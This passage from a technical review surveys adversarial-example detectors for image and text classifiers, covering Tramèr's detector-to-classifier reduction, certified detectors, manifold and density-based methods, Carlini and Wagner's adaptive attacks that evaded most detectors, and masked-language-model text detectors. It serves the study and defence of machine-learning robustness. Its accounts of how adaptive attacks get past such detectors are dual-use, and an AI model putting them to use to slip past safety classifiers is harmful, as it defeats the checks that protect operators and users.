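| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
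| ImageNet, L∞ | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The claims for twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The exceptions are the two detectors with claims of 66% and 30%. Tramèr calls the implied classifiers far superior, which is true of most of them, but the one in the last row of the table leads by only two points.

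Raghuram and colleagues' claim for an MNIST detector with a budget of 8.9 cannot be right, because 8.9 is much more than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of another class. An attacker with that budget can replace most digits with a real image of a different digit, and a detector that accepts clean images would accept that image too. This definition counts the replacement as a successful attack if the classifier labels the new digit correctly, so the definition does not make sense at such large budgets.

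Tramèr chose the survey's detectors partly because their published figures were easy to convert. An AUROC alone cannot be converted because it does not specify a threshold. Twelve in 14 is therefore not an estimate for the whole field. The comparison also uses the same few adversarially trained classifiers at every budget, and models trained specifically for the larger budgets might narrow some of the gaps.

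A designer could also object that the original claim was narrower. Most of the 14 detectors had only static tests, and Tramèr reads their results as estimates of the worst case. Catching 95% of the images from one fixed attack implies nothing about a robust classifier, since the proof requires g to withstand every point within ε. The objection is sound, but a designer who makes it must give up the claim that the detector is robust. Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors, as one would expect from the theorem.

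### Whether slow classifiers should surprise anyone

The theorem does not refute any of these detectors outright, because robust classification could be achievable with enough computation for each input, and the detectors could have shown this by accident. The more likely that is, the weaker the survey is as evidence against the detectors.

Tramèr thinks this is unlikely because robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computation. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved for an artificial task that a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still fall far short on new ones, so training already succeeds on the data it is given. In addition, the classifier in Tramèr's proof uses its extra computation only when classifying an input,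 which should help less than unlimited computation during training. Many of the detectors also applied a simple statistical test to a network's hidden representations, which is unlikely to have produced a breakthrough that years of work on classifiers had missed.

Tramèr acknowledges that none of this is a proof. Designers whose detection results imply a record-breaking classifier should say so and expect the scrutiny that such a record would get.

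### The comparison with newer classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since the survey, and a better classifier makes a detector's claim less suspicious. The leaderboard figures Bunzel compiled in 2026 are enough to recheck some of those claims, because a model's robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows.

No CIFAR-10 model there exceeds 75.28% at 8/255, so none can exceed it at 10/255 or 13/255. The claims of 81% at 20/255 and 80% at 26/255 imply classifiers that reach those accuracies at 10/255 and 13/255, which would still beat every model there. The best ImageNet model reaches 62.12% at 4/255, while the claim of 76% at 10/255 implies a classifier that reaches 76% at 5/255. These three comparisons hold even though the newer models may use extra training data, which the models in the original CIFAR-10 comparison could not.

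The gaps have shrunk, however. On CIFAR-10, the claimed 81% was 22 points ahead of the classifier in the survey and is now at least 6 points ahead of the leaderboard. On ImageNet, one detector's results imply 68% at the small budget of 1/255, against 55% for the classifier in the survey. The current leader's accuracy at 1/255 must be between its 62.12% at 4/255 and its clean accuracy of 78.80%, so it may already exceed the detector's 68%.

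The L∞ leaderboard cannot settle claims about L2 distance. An L2 budget of 1.45 includes every L∞ perturbation of up to about 6.7/255, so the classifier implied by Miller and colleagues would have at least 75% robust accuracy at that L∞ budget, which is now comparable to the best models. But the classifier would also have to withstand large changes to a few pixels, which an L∞ budget of this size excludes.

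### Detectors that come with a proof

A certified system comes with a proof that, for a stated share of inputs, it withstands every perturbation within the budget, so no later attack can lower that share. Tramèr compared a certified classifier published by Huan Zhang and colleagues in 2020 with a certified detector published by Sheikholeslami and colleagues in 2021. On CIFAR-10, the classifier has 39% certified robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and the detector has 37% with detection at 8/255. When both budgets double, the figures are 33% and 32%.

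These pairs are close to what the two theorems predict, and the certified detector has the advantage of running quickly. Tramèr takes them as some support for the view that detection is easier by only a factor of two in distance. Two pairs of numbers are weak evidence, though, and the theorem means less for certified systems because anyone can certify a robust classifier slowly by checking every point within the budget. A slow classifier with a better certificate would therefore not be surprising.

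In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues aimed to make certified detection fast enough for real-time use. Their method uses two quantities. The margin q of an input is the network's score for its chosen label minus its score for the runner-up, so it is never negative. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the scores can change, so moving the input by some distance moves the list of scores by at most L times that distance.

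Suppose an attack of size at most ε changes the label from a to b. The clean input's margin is at most its a-score minus its b-score, and the altered input's margin is at most its b-score minus its a-score. The sum of the two margins is therefore at most the fall in the a-score plus the rise in the b-score. In L2 distance that total cannot exceed √2 times the movement of the whole list of scores, which gives

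q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε.

An attacker who can make only small changes to an image can push it just over a boundary between labels but not far beyond it. The detector does not have access to x, but q(x) is at least zero, so rejecting every input with a margin of √2 · L · ε or less catches every successful attack within the distance limit, however the attacker found it.

The guarantee covers only missed attacks. A detector that rejected everything would also satisfy it, so the false-positive rate is the real test. Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to SortNet, a network built so that L is known, and a related detector to VGG16, a standard network for which it is not:

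| L2 budget on CIFAR-10 | SortNet: clean images rejected | VGG16: clean images rejected | VGG16: attacks rejected with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | – | 15.3% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | – | – |

On SortNet, the certificate covers all successful attacks within the budget. At a budget of 0.1, the certified detector may reject few enough clean images to be usable, but 0.1 is small. The claimed budget for Miller and colleagues' detector was 29 times as large. At 1.0, the certified detector rejects nearly every clean image.

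The rejection rate is this high partly because Zhang and colleagues require the detector to catch attacks on every clean image, including images it would reject even unaltered. Those images are never counted as correct in robust accuracy with detection anyway. If the detector only had to catch attacks on clean images it accepts, their inequality would allow a threshold about half as high, because when q(x) is above half of √2 · L · ε, the margin of any successful attack on x must be below half of it. At a budget of 1.0, the detector could then use the threshold for 0.5 and would reject 58.5% of clean images instead of 95%.

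For VGG16 no useful value of L is available, so the detector estimates one by running a ten-step attack of size at most ε on the input it receives and measuring how far the margin falls. With this estimate, most of the terms in the rejection rule cancel, and the detector rejects the input if its own attack changed the label. This is Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, with a quick attack in place of the exhaustive search and a radius of ε instead of ε/2. The detector takes about 0.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

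The false-positive rate is then the share of clean images whose label a ten-step attack can change. On an ordinary network at a budget of 0.5, that share is 92.7%. A more robust classifier lowers this rate. Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained a VGG16 and used it to test a companion detector, which also takes into account the input's distance from a nearby high-margin point. At the same budget, the companion detector's false-positive rate fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and it still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

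The certificates on VGG16 are weaker than those on SortNet. The detector rejected all the attacks in the main CIFAR-10 test, but a rejection counts as certified only if the estimate of L is large enough for that particular pair of clean and altered images. Checking this condition requires the clean original, so a researcher who made the attack can do it but an operator who receives a single image cannot. The evidence for the remaining attacks is experimental. Zhang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack designed to find the largest possible margin for a wrong label. It never got past the detector on CIFAR-10 and got past it at most 2.8% of the time on ImageNet. They did not design the attack to directly make the detector's own ten-step attack fail, though that might have worked better.

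### Attacks the theorem does not cover

Tramèr's proof uses the triangle inequality, so it works only for distances that satisfy that inequality. L2 and L∞ do, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch does not. A patch is a connected block of pixels that the attacker may change at will, like a sticker on a road sign, and its size is the number of pixels in the block. Suppose an attacker changes a 5-by-5 block in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, then another in the bottom right corner. Each change has size 25, but the smallest single rectangle that contains both is the whole image, so the combined change has size 1,024, which is more than the sum of the two sizes.

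A detector that withstands one patch therefore does not yield a classifier that withstands half a patch. The same steps prove a weaker result. If a detector withstands any two patches, the slow search yields a classifier that withstands one, because undoing the attacker's patch is itself a one-patch change. Designers who test their detectors against single patches do not claim that they withstand two, so the theorem cannot be used to check their results.

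The theorem also does not guarantee a fast classifier, even from a fast detector. Garg and colleagues (2020) and Bubeck and colleagues (2018) described artificial data on which, under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient procedure can learn a robust classifier even though one exists. An efficient detector for such data would not contradict these results, since the theorem would only turn it into a slow classifier. Tramèr lists finding a reduction that preserves running time as the main open problem and considers such a reduction implausible, at least by this method.

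Finally, the argument starts from a clean input x, so it does not apply to Goodfellow's example of an apple in a mesh bag, which is not a small change to any clean photograph.

### Detection and mitigation with no limit on distance

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, limit the resources of both attacker and defender instead of the distance between an attacker's input and a clean one. A trainer produces a model f and gives it to the attacker, the attacker sends back a batch of inputs, and the defender responds. In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the batch, and the defence succeeds if the batch is flagged or f's answers are nearly all correct. In defence by mitigation, the defender also supplies its own answers, which replace f's in that test. Both definitions also require the defender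 to flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

A classification task has a detector if and only if it has a mitigator. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning f's answers together with its own flag. A mitigator becomes a detector by comparing its answers with f's and raising a flag if many differ. This works because each input has exactly one correct label, so f must be wrong wherever it disagrees with a correct answer from the mitigator.

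This equivalence takes almost no extra computation, which Gluch and Goldwasser contrast with the slow search in Tramèr's proof. But a mitigator may still flag a batch instead of answering it, while the classifier in Tramèr's theorem has no reject option. The newer result therefore does not provide a fast way to turn a detector into a classifier that always answers correctly.

Comparing the mitigator's answers with f's doesn't work for generative tasks, where an input can have many valid outputs. Two good models may answer the same question differently, so a detector based on this comparison would probably flag nearly everything. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that no method can turn every successful mitigator into a successful detector, by constructing a task that has the former but not the latter.

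In this task, every input has a level of difficulty, and a valid answer to an input at level k is another input at least about √k levels higher. The number of training examples needed to learn to answer at level k is proportional to k. An attacker can repeatedly feed the model its own answers, and a model trained on K examples will reach a level it cannot handle after roughly √K rounds. Half of all inputs are encrypted, which hides their level from the defender. The attacker encrypts its own inputs and holds the key, so it can track their level and stop at the first one the model gets wrong. To a detector, that input looks like any other encrypted input.

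A mitigator does not need to recognise the attack. It draws on the order of √K fresh examples (100 when K = 10,000), enough to go slightly further than the model could, and the encryption scheme lets it compute an answer without reading the input. The detector fails even when it can use far more examples than the trainer did and the attacker can use only a handful. The result depends on several cryptographic assumptions and uses a task constructed only for the proof. It shows that detection can be strictly harder than mitigation for generative models, but not whether it is for any task people care about.

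The April 2025 version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper gives the equivalence for classification and one generative task, with training examples as the scarce resource. The July 2025 version adds a second generative task, where the scarce resource is running time.

The October 2026 revision has a new title, and its main question is now whether a task has either a defence or a "transferable attack", meaning inputs that look natural and fool every defender of limited size. Every learnable classification task has one of the two once the stronger side's resources are the square of the other's. The proof again compares two sets of labels and works only if each input has a single correct label. The revision also describes a generative task that has neither when the gap in resources is slightly smaller, although a defender that computes for longer after seeing the input still succeeds. It is an open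 question whether every generative task has one or the other at the full quadratic gap.

The revision also bears on Tramèr's premise that extra computation at the time of answering does little for robustness. Such computation provably helps in the generative task. For image classifiers, however, Gluch and Goldwasser cite evidence that supports the premise. Croce and colleagues (2022) ran adaptive tests on defences that do extra computation on each input, and found that none improved on ordinary robust models and all took longer to answer.

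## Inputs that natural data would not produce

A definition based on distance requires the clean original, which a detector does not have. Under the third definition, an input is adversarial if the model gets it wrong and natural data would be very unlikely to produce it. A detector built on this definition needs only a description of natural data, so in principle it could catch attacks that nobody has invented yet.

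Researchers describe adversarial inputs as coming from a different distribution than clean ones or, geometrically, as lying off the data manifold. A 28-by-28 image of a printed letter contains 784 numbers, but the letter, font, size, slant, rotation and position determine all of them. Images of letters therefore form a thin, curved surface in a 784-dimensional space, and a random point in that space almost certainly looks like static.

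### Sets of inputs and single inputs

The claim that adversarial inputs have a different distribution is about sets of inputs, but a detector usually has to judge whether a single input is improbable. A set can be distributed differently from natural data even if none of its members is improbable. For example, a hundred MNIST digits that were all sevens would be a very strange sample, though each seven might be ordinary.

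Suppose a feature appears in 50% of clean images and 60% of adversarial ones. Among 1,000 clean images it appears about 500 times, give or take 16, so a batch of 1,000 adversarial images with about 600 appearances stands out. But if half of all images are adversarial, a detector that uses this feature to judge images one at a time is right only 55% of the time.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that adversarial inputs, as a group, must be distributed differently from the training data, because a classifier does well on inputs distributed like its training data and badly on adversarial ones. The argument works, but it applies equally to the unaltered test images that a classifier gets wrong. As a group, these also differ from the training data, even though every one of them is natural data.

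### A test for batches and an extra class

To check their claim, Grosse and colleagues used a standard two-sample test:

1. Take one sample of clean inputs and one of suspicious inputs.
2. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them. This is the largest gap between the two samples' average values of f, where f ranges over a fixed family of smooth functions.
3. Resample the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the MMD would be by chance if both samples came from the same distribution.
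4. If chance would produce so large a value less than 5% of the time, conclude that the distributions differ.

The experiments covered MNIST, a collection of Android apps and medical data. For most attacks, 50 adversarial inputs were enough for the test to find a difference in all 200 repetitions. An attack on MNIST that altered about 20 pixels per image required 100 inputs, and 500 were not enough for an attack on decision trees that altered about one pixel.

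The test detects differences of any kind, including harmless ones. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues found that the MMD from the training images was 0.105 for unaltered test images, 0.603 for the strongest one-step gradient attack they measured, and 1.021 for blurred images, which was higher than for any attack. The energy distance, a second measure, was much larger for the gradient attack than for the blurred images, so which images count as furthest from natural data depends on the statistic.

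A batch test also gives no decision on single inputs, so it cannot identify which ones an attacker has altered, and Tramèr's reduction does not apply to it. The test weakens when the attacker mixes a few adversarial inputs with many clean ones. Grosse and colleagues therefore added a detector for single inputs. They trained a classifier, attacked it to produce adversarial versions of the training images, and trained a new classifier with an extra class for the adversarial images. A third of each training batch was adversarial.

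On MNIST, the new classifier assigned to the extra class more than 99% of one-step gradient attacks and 84% of attacks that change a few well-chosen pixels. It rejected about 0.5% of clean images. The attacks targeted the new classifier itself, so the test was partly adaptive, but neither attack method was the strongest available.

The extra class worked much less well against attacks other than the one used in training. A model trained on gradient attacks caught under 10% of few-pixel attacks, although a model trained on few-pixel attacks still caught 97% of gradient attacks of the usual size. The first model had learned to recognise one kind of unnatural image rather than unnatural images in general. Grosse and colleagues note that training on samples from the whole input space outside the natural classes would in theory remove the need to assume any particular attack, but is infeasible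 in practice.

### A density score

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) start from the geometric version in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They argue that moving along the data manifold can turn an image of one class into an image of another, whereas an adversarial perturbation doesn't change the true class, so it must push the image off the manifold. This doesn't quite follow, because some movements along the manifold, such as slanting a digit slightly, don't change the class either.

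Their detector estimates how densely the training data surround an input. It uses the hidden representation φ(x) from the network's last inner layer, where they expect the manifold to have a simpler shape than among the pixels. If the classifier gives x the label t, and Xₜ is the set of training inputs with that label, the density score is

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over all xᵢ in Xₜ.

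Each training input contributes nearly 1 if its representation is close to that of x and nearly 0 if it is far away. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. With σ = 1 and two training inputs at distances 1 and 2, the score is (0.368 + 0.018)/2, or about 0.19. At distances 3 and 4 it is about 0.00006. The detector rejects inputs with low scores.

This should catch an adversarial input that lies far from the training data of the class the model assigns to it. Feinman and colleagues expected it to work less well on inputs close to those data, so they also measured the model's uncertainty. They ran each input through the network 50 times, switching off random units each time (a technique called dropout), and measured how much the output varied. This variation tends to be high near a boundary between classes.

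The two signals complement each other. When an attack on CIFAR-10 stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty rose for 83% of images and density fell for 76%. When the attack continued well past the boundary, uncertainty rose for only 4% of images, but density fell for 99%. Neither signal would detect an adversarial input that lies deep inside the wrong class and close to that class's training data.

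A combined detector, trained on examples of the attacks, had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Feinman and colleagues counted images with random noise as clean, and matched the amount of noise to the size of the adversarial perturbations. This made the test harder and more realistic. But the detector was meant to flag images that lie off the manifold, and random noise moves an image off it too, so by that reasoning the noisy images should have counted as positives.

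### Reconstruction error and a definition of "natural"

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, define the terms explicitly. For a given task, an input x is natural if the process that generates data for the task produces x with non-negligible probability. Since nobody knows that process exactly, they approximate the set of natural inputs, N, by existing datasets such as MNIST. They write g(x) for people's prevailing judgement, which is either a class or "unlikely to come from this task". An input x is then adversarial for a classifier f if

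f(x) ≠ g(x) and x is not in N.

The second condition excludes unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Meng and Chen exclude them because researchers already count such images as ordinary test errors, and because an attacker would have to collect and label vast numbers of natural images to find them.

The definition is meant to cover only inputs that an attacker made, but its formula does not include an attacker. A digit classifier has to label a photograph of a tiger as some digit, and people would judge the photograph unlikely to come from the task. The photograph therefore meets both conditions, even if someone submitted it by accident.

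MagNet's main detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder to copy clean images, without using any adversarial ones.
2. For a new input x, compute the reconstruction error E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖, where ae(x) is the autoencoder's copy.
3. Reject x if E(x) exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the detector rejects at most a set share of clean images (0.1% for MNIST).
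4. Otherwise, classify the copy ae(x) instead of x.

The autoencoder has only learned to copy natural images, so it should copy unnatural ones badly. The last step is for inputs just off the manifold, which the autoencoder should move back towards the manifold. Some attacks on CIFAR-10 produced images with small reconstruction errors, so Meng and Chen added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x with those for the autoencoder's output, ae(x).

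In static tests with ten attacks, MagNet rejected or correctly classified at least 92% of adversarial images on MNIST and at least 76% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

Meng and Chen also tested the last step alone, with the detectors removed, against an attacker who knew the autoencoder. Accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images was at most 0.1%. They argue that any defended system is another imperfect classifier, so an attacker who knows everything about it will always find errors. To keep the attacker from knowing which autoencoder was in use, they trained eight different ones and picked one at random, which raised accuracy to about 81%.

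The attacker targeted one of the eight autoencoders, and the defender picked the same one an eighth of the time. Accuracy was near zero in those cases and about 92.5% otherwise, which accounts for almost all of the 81% average. Meng and Chen assume that an attacker could not fool all the autoencoders at once, but they did not test this.

### The re-test of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the extra class, the two-sample test and both of Feinman and colleagues' signals. At each of their three levels of attacker knowledge, they used their own attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. Even when the attacker did not know about the detector, six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers had reported.

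An attacker with full knowledge who can make changes of any size nearly always succeeds, so Carlini and Wagner measured how large the changes had to be. For scale, an L2 distance of 2.05 on MNIST is about the same as turning four black pixels white.

| Detector and data | Static attacks caught | Mean L2 distortion, no detector | Mean L2 distortion, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
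| Density score, MNIST | no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty, MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Metzen and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | 81%, while rejecting 28% of clean images | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The extra class caught nearly all static attacks on MNIST, but adaptive attacks succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger. Attackers who knew the type of detector but not its parameters trained their own copy on other data and attacked that, and 98% of the resulting images also fooled the real system. Grosse and colleagues had made no claims for the extra class on CIFAR-10, where it had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of static attacks.

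The two-sample test found no difference between clean and adversarial images, either with 100 MNIST images or with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. But on MNIST, the extra class had caught 98.5% of images made with the same attack method, so the distributions did differ, and the test was too weak to detect the difference from the pixels.

The density score did better on MNIST. Evading it took an average distortion of 3.81, at which people begin to notice the changes. The attack worked equally well with a separate 5% sample in place of the defender's training data. On CIFAR-10, the score failed even in the static test. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with the closest adversarial example they could find, and 80% of the time the adversarial example had the higher density, which the detector treats as a sign that an image is more natural.

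Feinman and colleagues had found almost the opposite. When they attacked CIFAR-10 images with one of Carlini and Wagner's methods, density fell for 92% of them. But they used a different network and the variant of the attack that changes as few pixels as possible, with an average L2 distance of 2.70. The re-test used the variant that keeps the L2 distance small, and attacks on an unprotected CIFAR-10 network needed a distance of only 0.169. Large changes can evidently lower the density, but an attacker does not have to make them.

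Dropout uncertainty is the only one of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner say they did not completely break. It measures how unstable the network's answer is, rather than how far the input lies from the data. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of static attacks, and adaptive attacks had to change images about five times as much to evade it, though people still could not see the changes. Attacks designed to work whichever units were switched off still succeeded 98% of the time. This makes it less plausible that picking one of eight autoencoders at random would stop a determined attacker.

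Detectors of unnatural inputs did so well on MNIST because of the borders of its images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial digits differ from clean ones in certain statistical components that barely vary in clean data. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST and which ordinary attacks change slightly. The difference is real, but it comes from how the dataset was assembled, and an attacker can avoid it by leaving the border unchanged. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

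Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial inputs from natural ones. In a footnote to their paper, Grosse and colleagues accept that their approach is vulnerable to attacks of this kind, but point out that such attacks need more computation. That matters if the attacker has little time or computing power.

The re-test also led to advice on evaluation:

- Test with the strongest known attacks. One-step gradient attacks are useful only as a first check.
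- Show that adaptive attacks fail.
- Report the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%, or the full curve, rather than accuracy alone. If half the inputs are adversarial, a detector with 60% accuracy may catch 20% of attacks without a false alarm, or catch 80% while rejecting 60% of clean images.
- Use more datasets than MNIST.
- Publish the code. Seven of the ten detectors came without it, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

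### Errors on the manifold

A better measure of naturalness would not help against natural inputs that the model gets wrong. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests whether an attacker can find such inputs, using a made-up task whose data manifold is known exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. All points on a sphere are equally probable.

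In "Adversarial Spheres", a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack then moved each point only along its own sphere, so that it stayed on the manifold and kept its true class. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

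A detector with a perfect model of the manifold would accept every one of these adversarial inputs, since each is exactly as probable as any other point on its sphere. The claim about single inputs is therefore false here. The claim about sets still holds, as the inputs would look unusual as a set because they cluster in the small regions where the network is wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors must lie close to most points on the inner sphere unless they are extraordinarily rare. If a model gets a share μ of the points on the sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

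Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only raises it to about 0.21.

In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. A model's errors are furthest from other points, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole. But even a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so most points are close to an error. This upper limit on the average distance to an error holds for any model, and the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to it.

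Adversarial examples can be avoided on this task, however. A simpler network with a shape suited to spheres learned the task perfectly from 50 million points. When trained on one million points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but adversarial examples still existed. The spheres are also an artificial case, and the attack on the original network found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

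Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for the same effect in images. They define an on-manifold adversarial example for an input x with label y as a perturbed version x̃ with

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

Here p is the true data distribution, so y must remain the most probable label for the altered image. To know the manifold exactly, they generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, slants, sizes and rotations. They attacked these images by changing the settings used to generate each letter, rather than changing its pixels directly. For images of handwriting, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold by training a separate generator for each class.

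Ordinary attacks did move images off the manifold. On the letters, the closest point on the manifold to an attacked image was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. This supports the detectors' assumption, at least for these attacks. But random noise would do much the same, because a thin surface in a high-dimensional space has many more directions leading off it than along it. Being off the manifold therefore doesn't distinguish an attack from harmless noise.

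Attacks along the manifold also succeeded on all four datasets, though they were much harder to find. They made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Some of these images were not strictly on the true manifold because the learned generators are imperfect, but this problem does not affect the letters. Stutz and colleagues regard such examples as ordinary generalisation errors, and found that training on them improves accuracy on clean images.

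Meng and Chen could consistently reply that these are test errors, which their definition excludes on purpose, but then a detector could satisfy the definition perfectly and still let an attacker through. The spheres also undermine their second reason for the exclusion, that natural errors take too much labour to find, because a gradient-based search found errors near the points it started from even though 20 million random tries found none.

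In another reply, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that if a model captures the data's invariances, meaning the changes that never affect the class, it can have adversarial examples only in low-density regions. On the spheres, the invariance is to rotation. A model with this invariance built in treats all points on a sphere alike, so an idealised one that has learned the training data classifies every natural point correctly. If it also becomes less certain away from the data, it can flag all other points.

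This makes the definition work for models that make no mistakes on natural data, but real image classifiers do make such mistakes. Nobody can list every change to a photograph that leaves its class the same, either.

The definition is also too broad. It covers blurred digits, noisy photographs and pictures of tigers sent to a digit classifier, which are all unlike the training data, though nobody made them to mislead. An operator may still want to reject some of these inputs because the classifier is unreliable on them. But a detector that flags them is detecting unfamiliar inputs, so its alarms are not evidence of an attack.

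### Masking and restoring words

The same assumption has since moved to text. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, use a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from their context. Because it has trained on huge amounts of ordinary text, they expect its suggestions to pull an unnatural sentence back towards the manifold of normal text. The detector works as follows:

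1. Hide one word of the input.
2. Have the language model suggest the k most likely words for the gap, with k = 3.
3. Run the classifier on each restored text and note whether the label differs from the one it gave the original input.
4. Repeat this for every word. The suspicion score is the share of restored texts whose label differs.
5. Reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

A ten-word sentence produces 30 restored texts. If nine of them get a different label, the score is 0.3. Restoration may undo an attacker's change to a text, but it should rarely change the label of a clean one.

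A 200-word review would need 600 runs of the classifier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reduced this number in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) by hiding only the 30% of words that most affect the classifier's loss, as measured by its gradient. The results changed very little in most settings.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on news articles and two sets of film reviews, with four classifiers and four attacks, giving 48 combinations. Two attacks replace words with near-synonyms, and the other two mainly introduce typing errors. Half of the test texts were adversarial. They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the news articles and the longer reviews, the version that hides every word had F1 scores from 0.89 to 0.985 and beat three earlier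 detectors in most settings.

They do not give false-positive rates in their main results, but the rates can sometimes be calculated from accuracy and F1. The detector scored 0.950 on both for one news classifier attacked with typing errors. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, this means the detector missed about 5% of attacks and rejected about 5% of clean texts. That would be a lot of false alarms for a service whose inputs are nearly all clean.

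Some of the evidence fits the manifold explanation. Detection generally improved when the language model had trained on more varied text, and F1 rose by about 1.5 points on average when the model was trained further on the same kind of text as the inputs. But when Zhang and colleagues left out the restoring step and classified the texts with words hidden, F1 for one news classifier fell only from 0.962 to 0.905 under a synonym attack. In that case at least, most of the signal came from how easily the label changed when a word was hidden. They also say that one of the synonym attacks is easy to detect because it leaves texts close to the boundary between classes.

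All four attacks were static. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would need a text whose wrong label survives masking and restoring, and that such a text should be hard to find because the language model has learned only normal text. They expect this to make adaptive attacks much harder, or even ineffective, but they did not run one. Their argument depends on the classifier labeling normal text correctly. If an attacker finds an ordinary sentence that the classifier gets wrong, the restored versions may be just as ordinary and get the same wrong label.

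## Inputs that exploit real but fragile patterns in the data

A detector of unnatural inputs works only if an attack leaves something in the input that natural data lack. Under the fourth definition, an input is adversarial if a small perturbation makes the model err by changing real but fragile patterns, called non-robust features. Such a perturbation might add nothing that natural data lack. For example, an attacker could give a picture of a dog the fragile patterns found in natural pictures of cats. The patterns themselves are natural, and only their presence in a picture of a dog is unusual.

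In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that real but fragile patterns are common in standard datasets. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that helps, including patterns people can't see.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It could measure how furry the animal in a picture is, for example. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

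E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

which means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to x. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second even with γ = 0. An attacker can therefore make it indicate the wrong class on average. A feature can be robust at one perturbation budget and non-robust at a larger one.

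In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and returns the sign of the total. Ordinary training favours useful features whether or not they are robust, while adversarial training penalises features that the attacker can reverse. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a version of this for artificial data in which robust features are sparse and non-robust ones are dense. On such data, ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust features, and adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones.

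### Training on one kind of feature at a time

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. They made a "robust" version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

1. Adversarially train a network with an L2 budget of 0.5.
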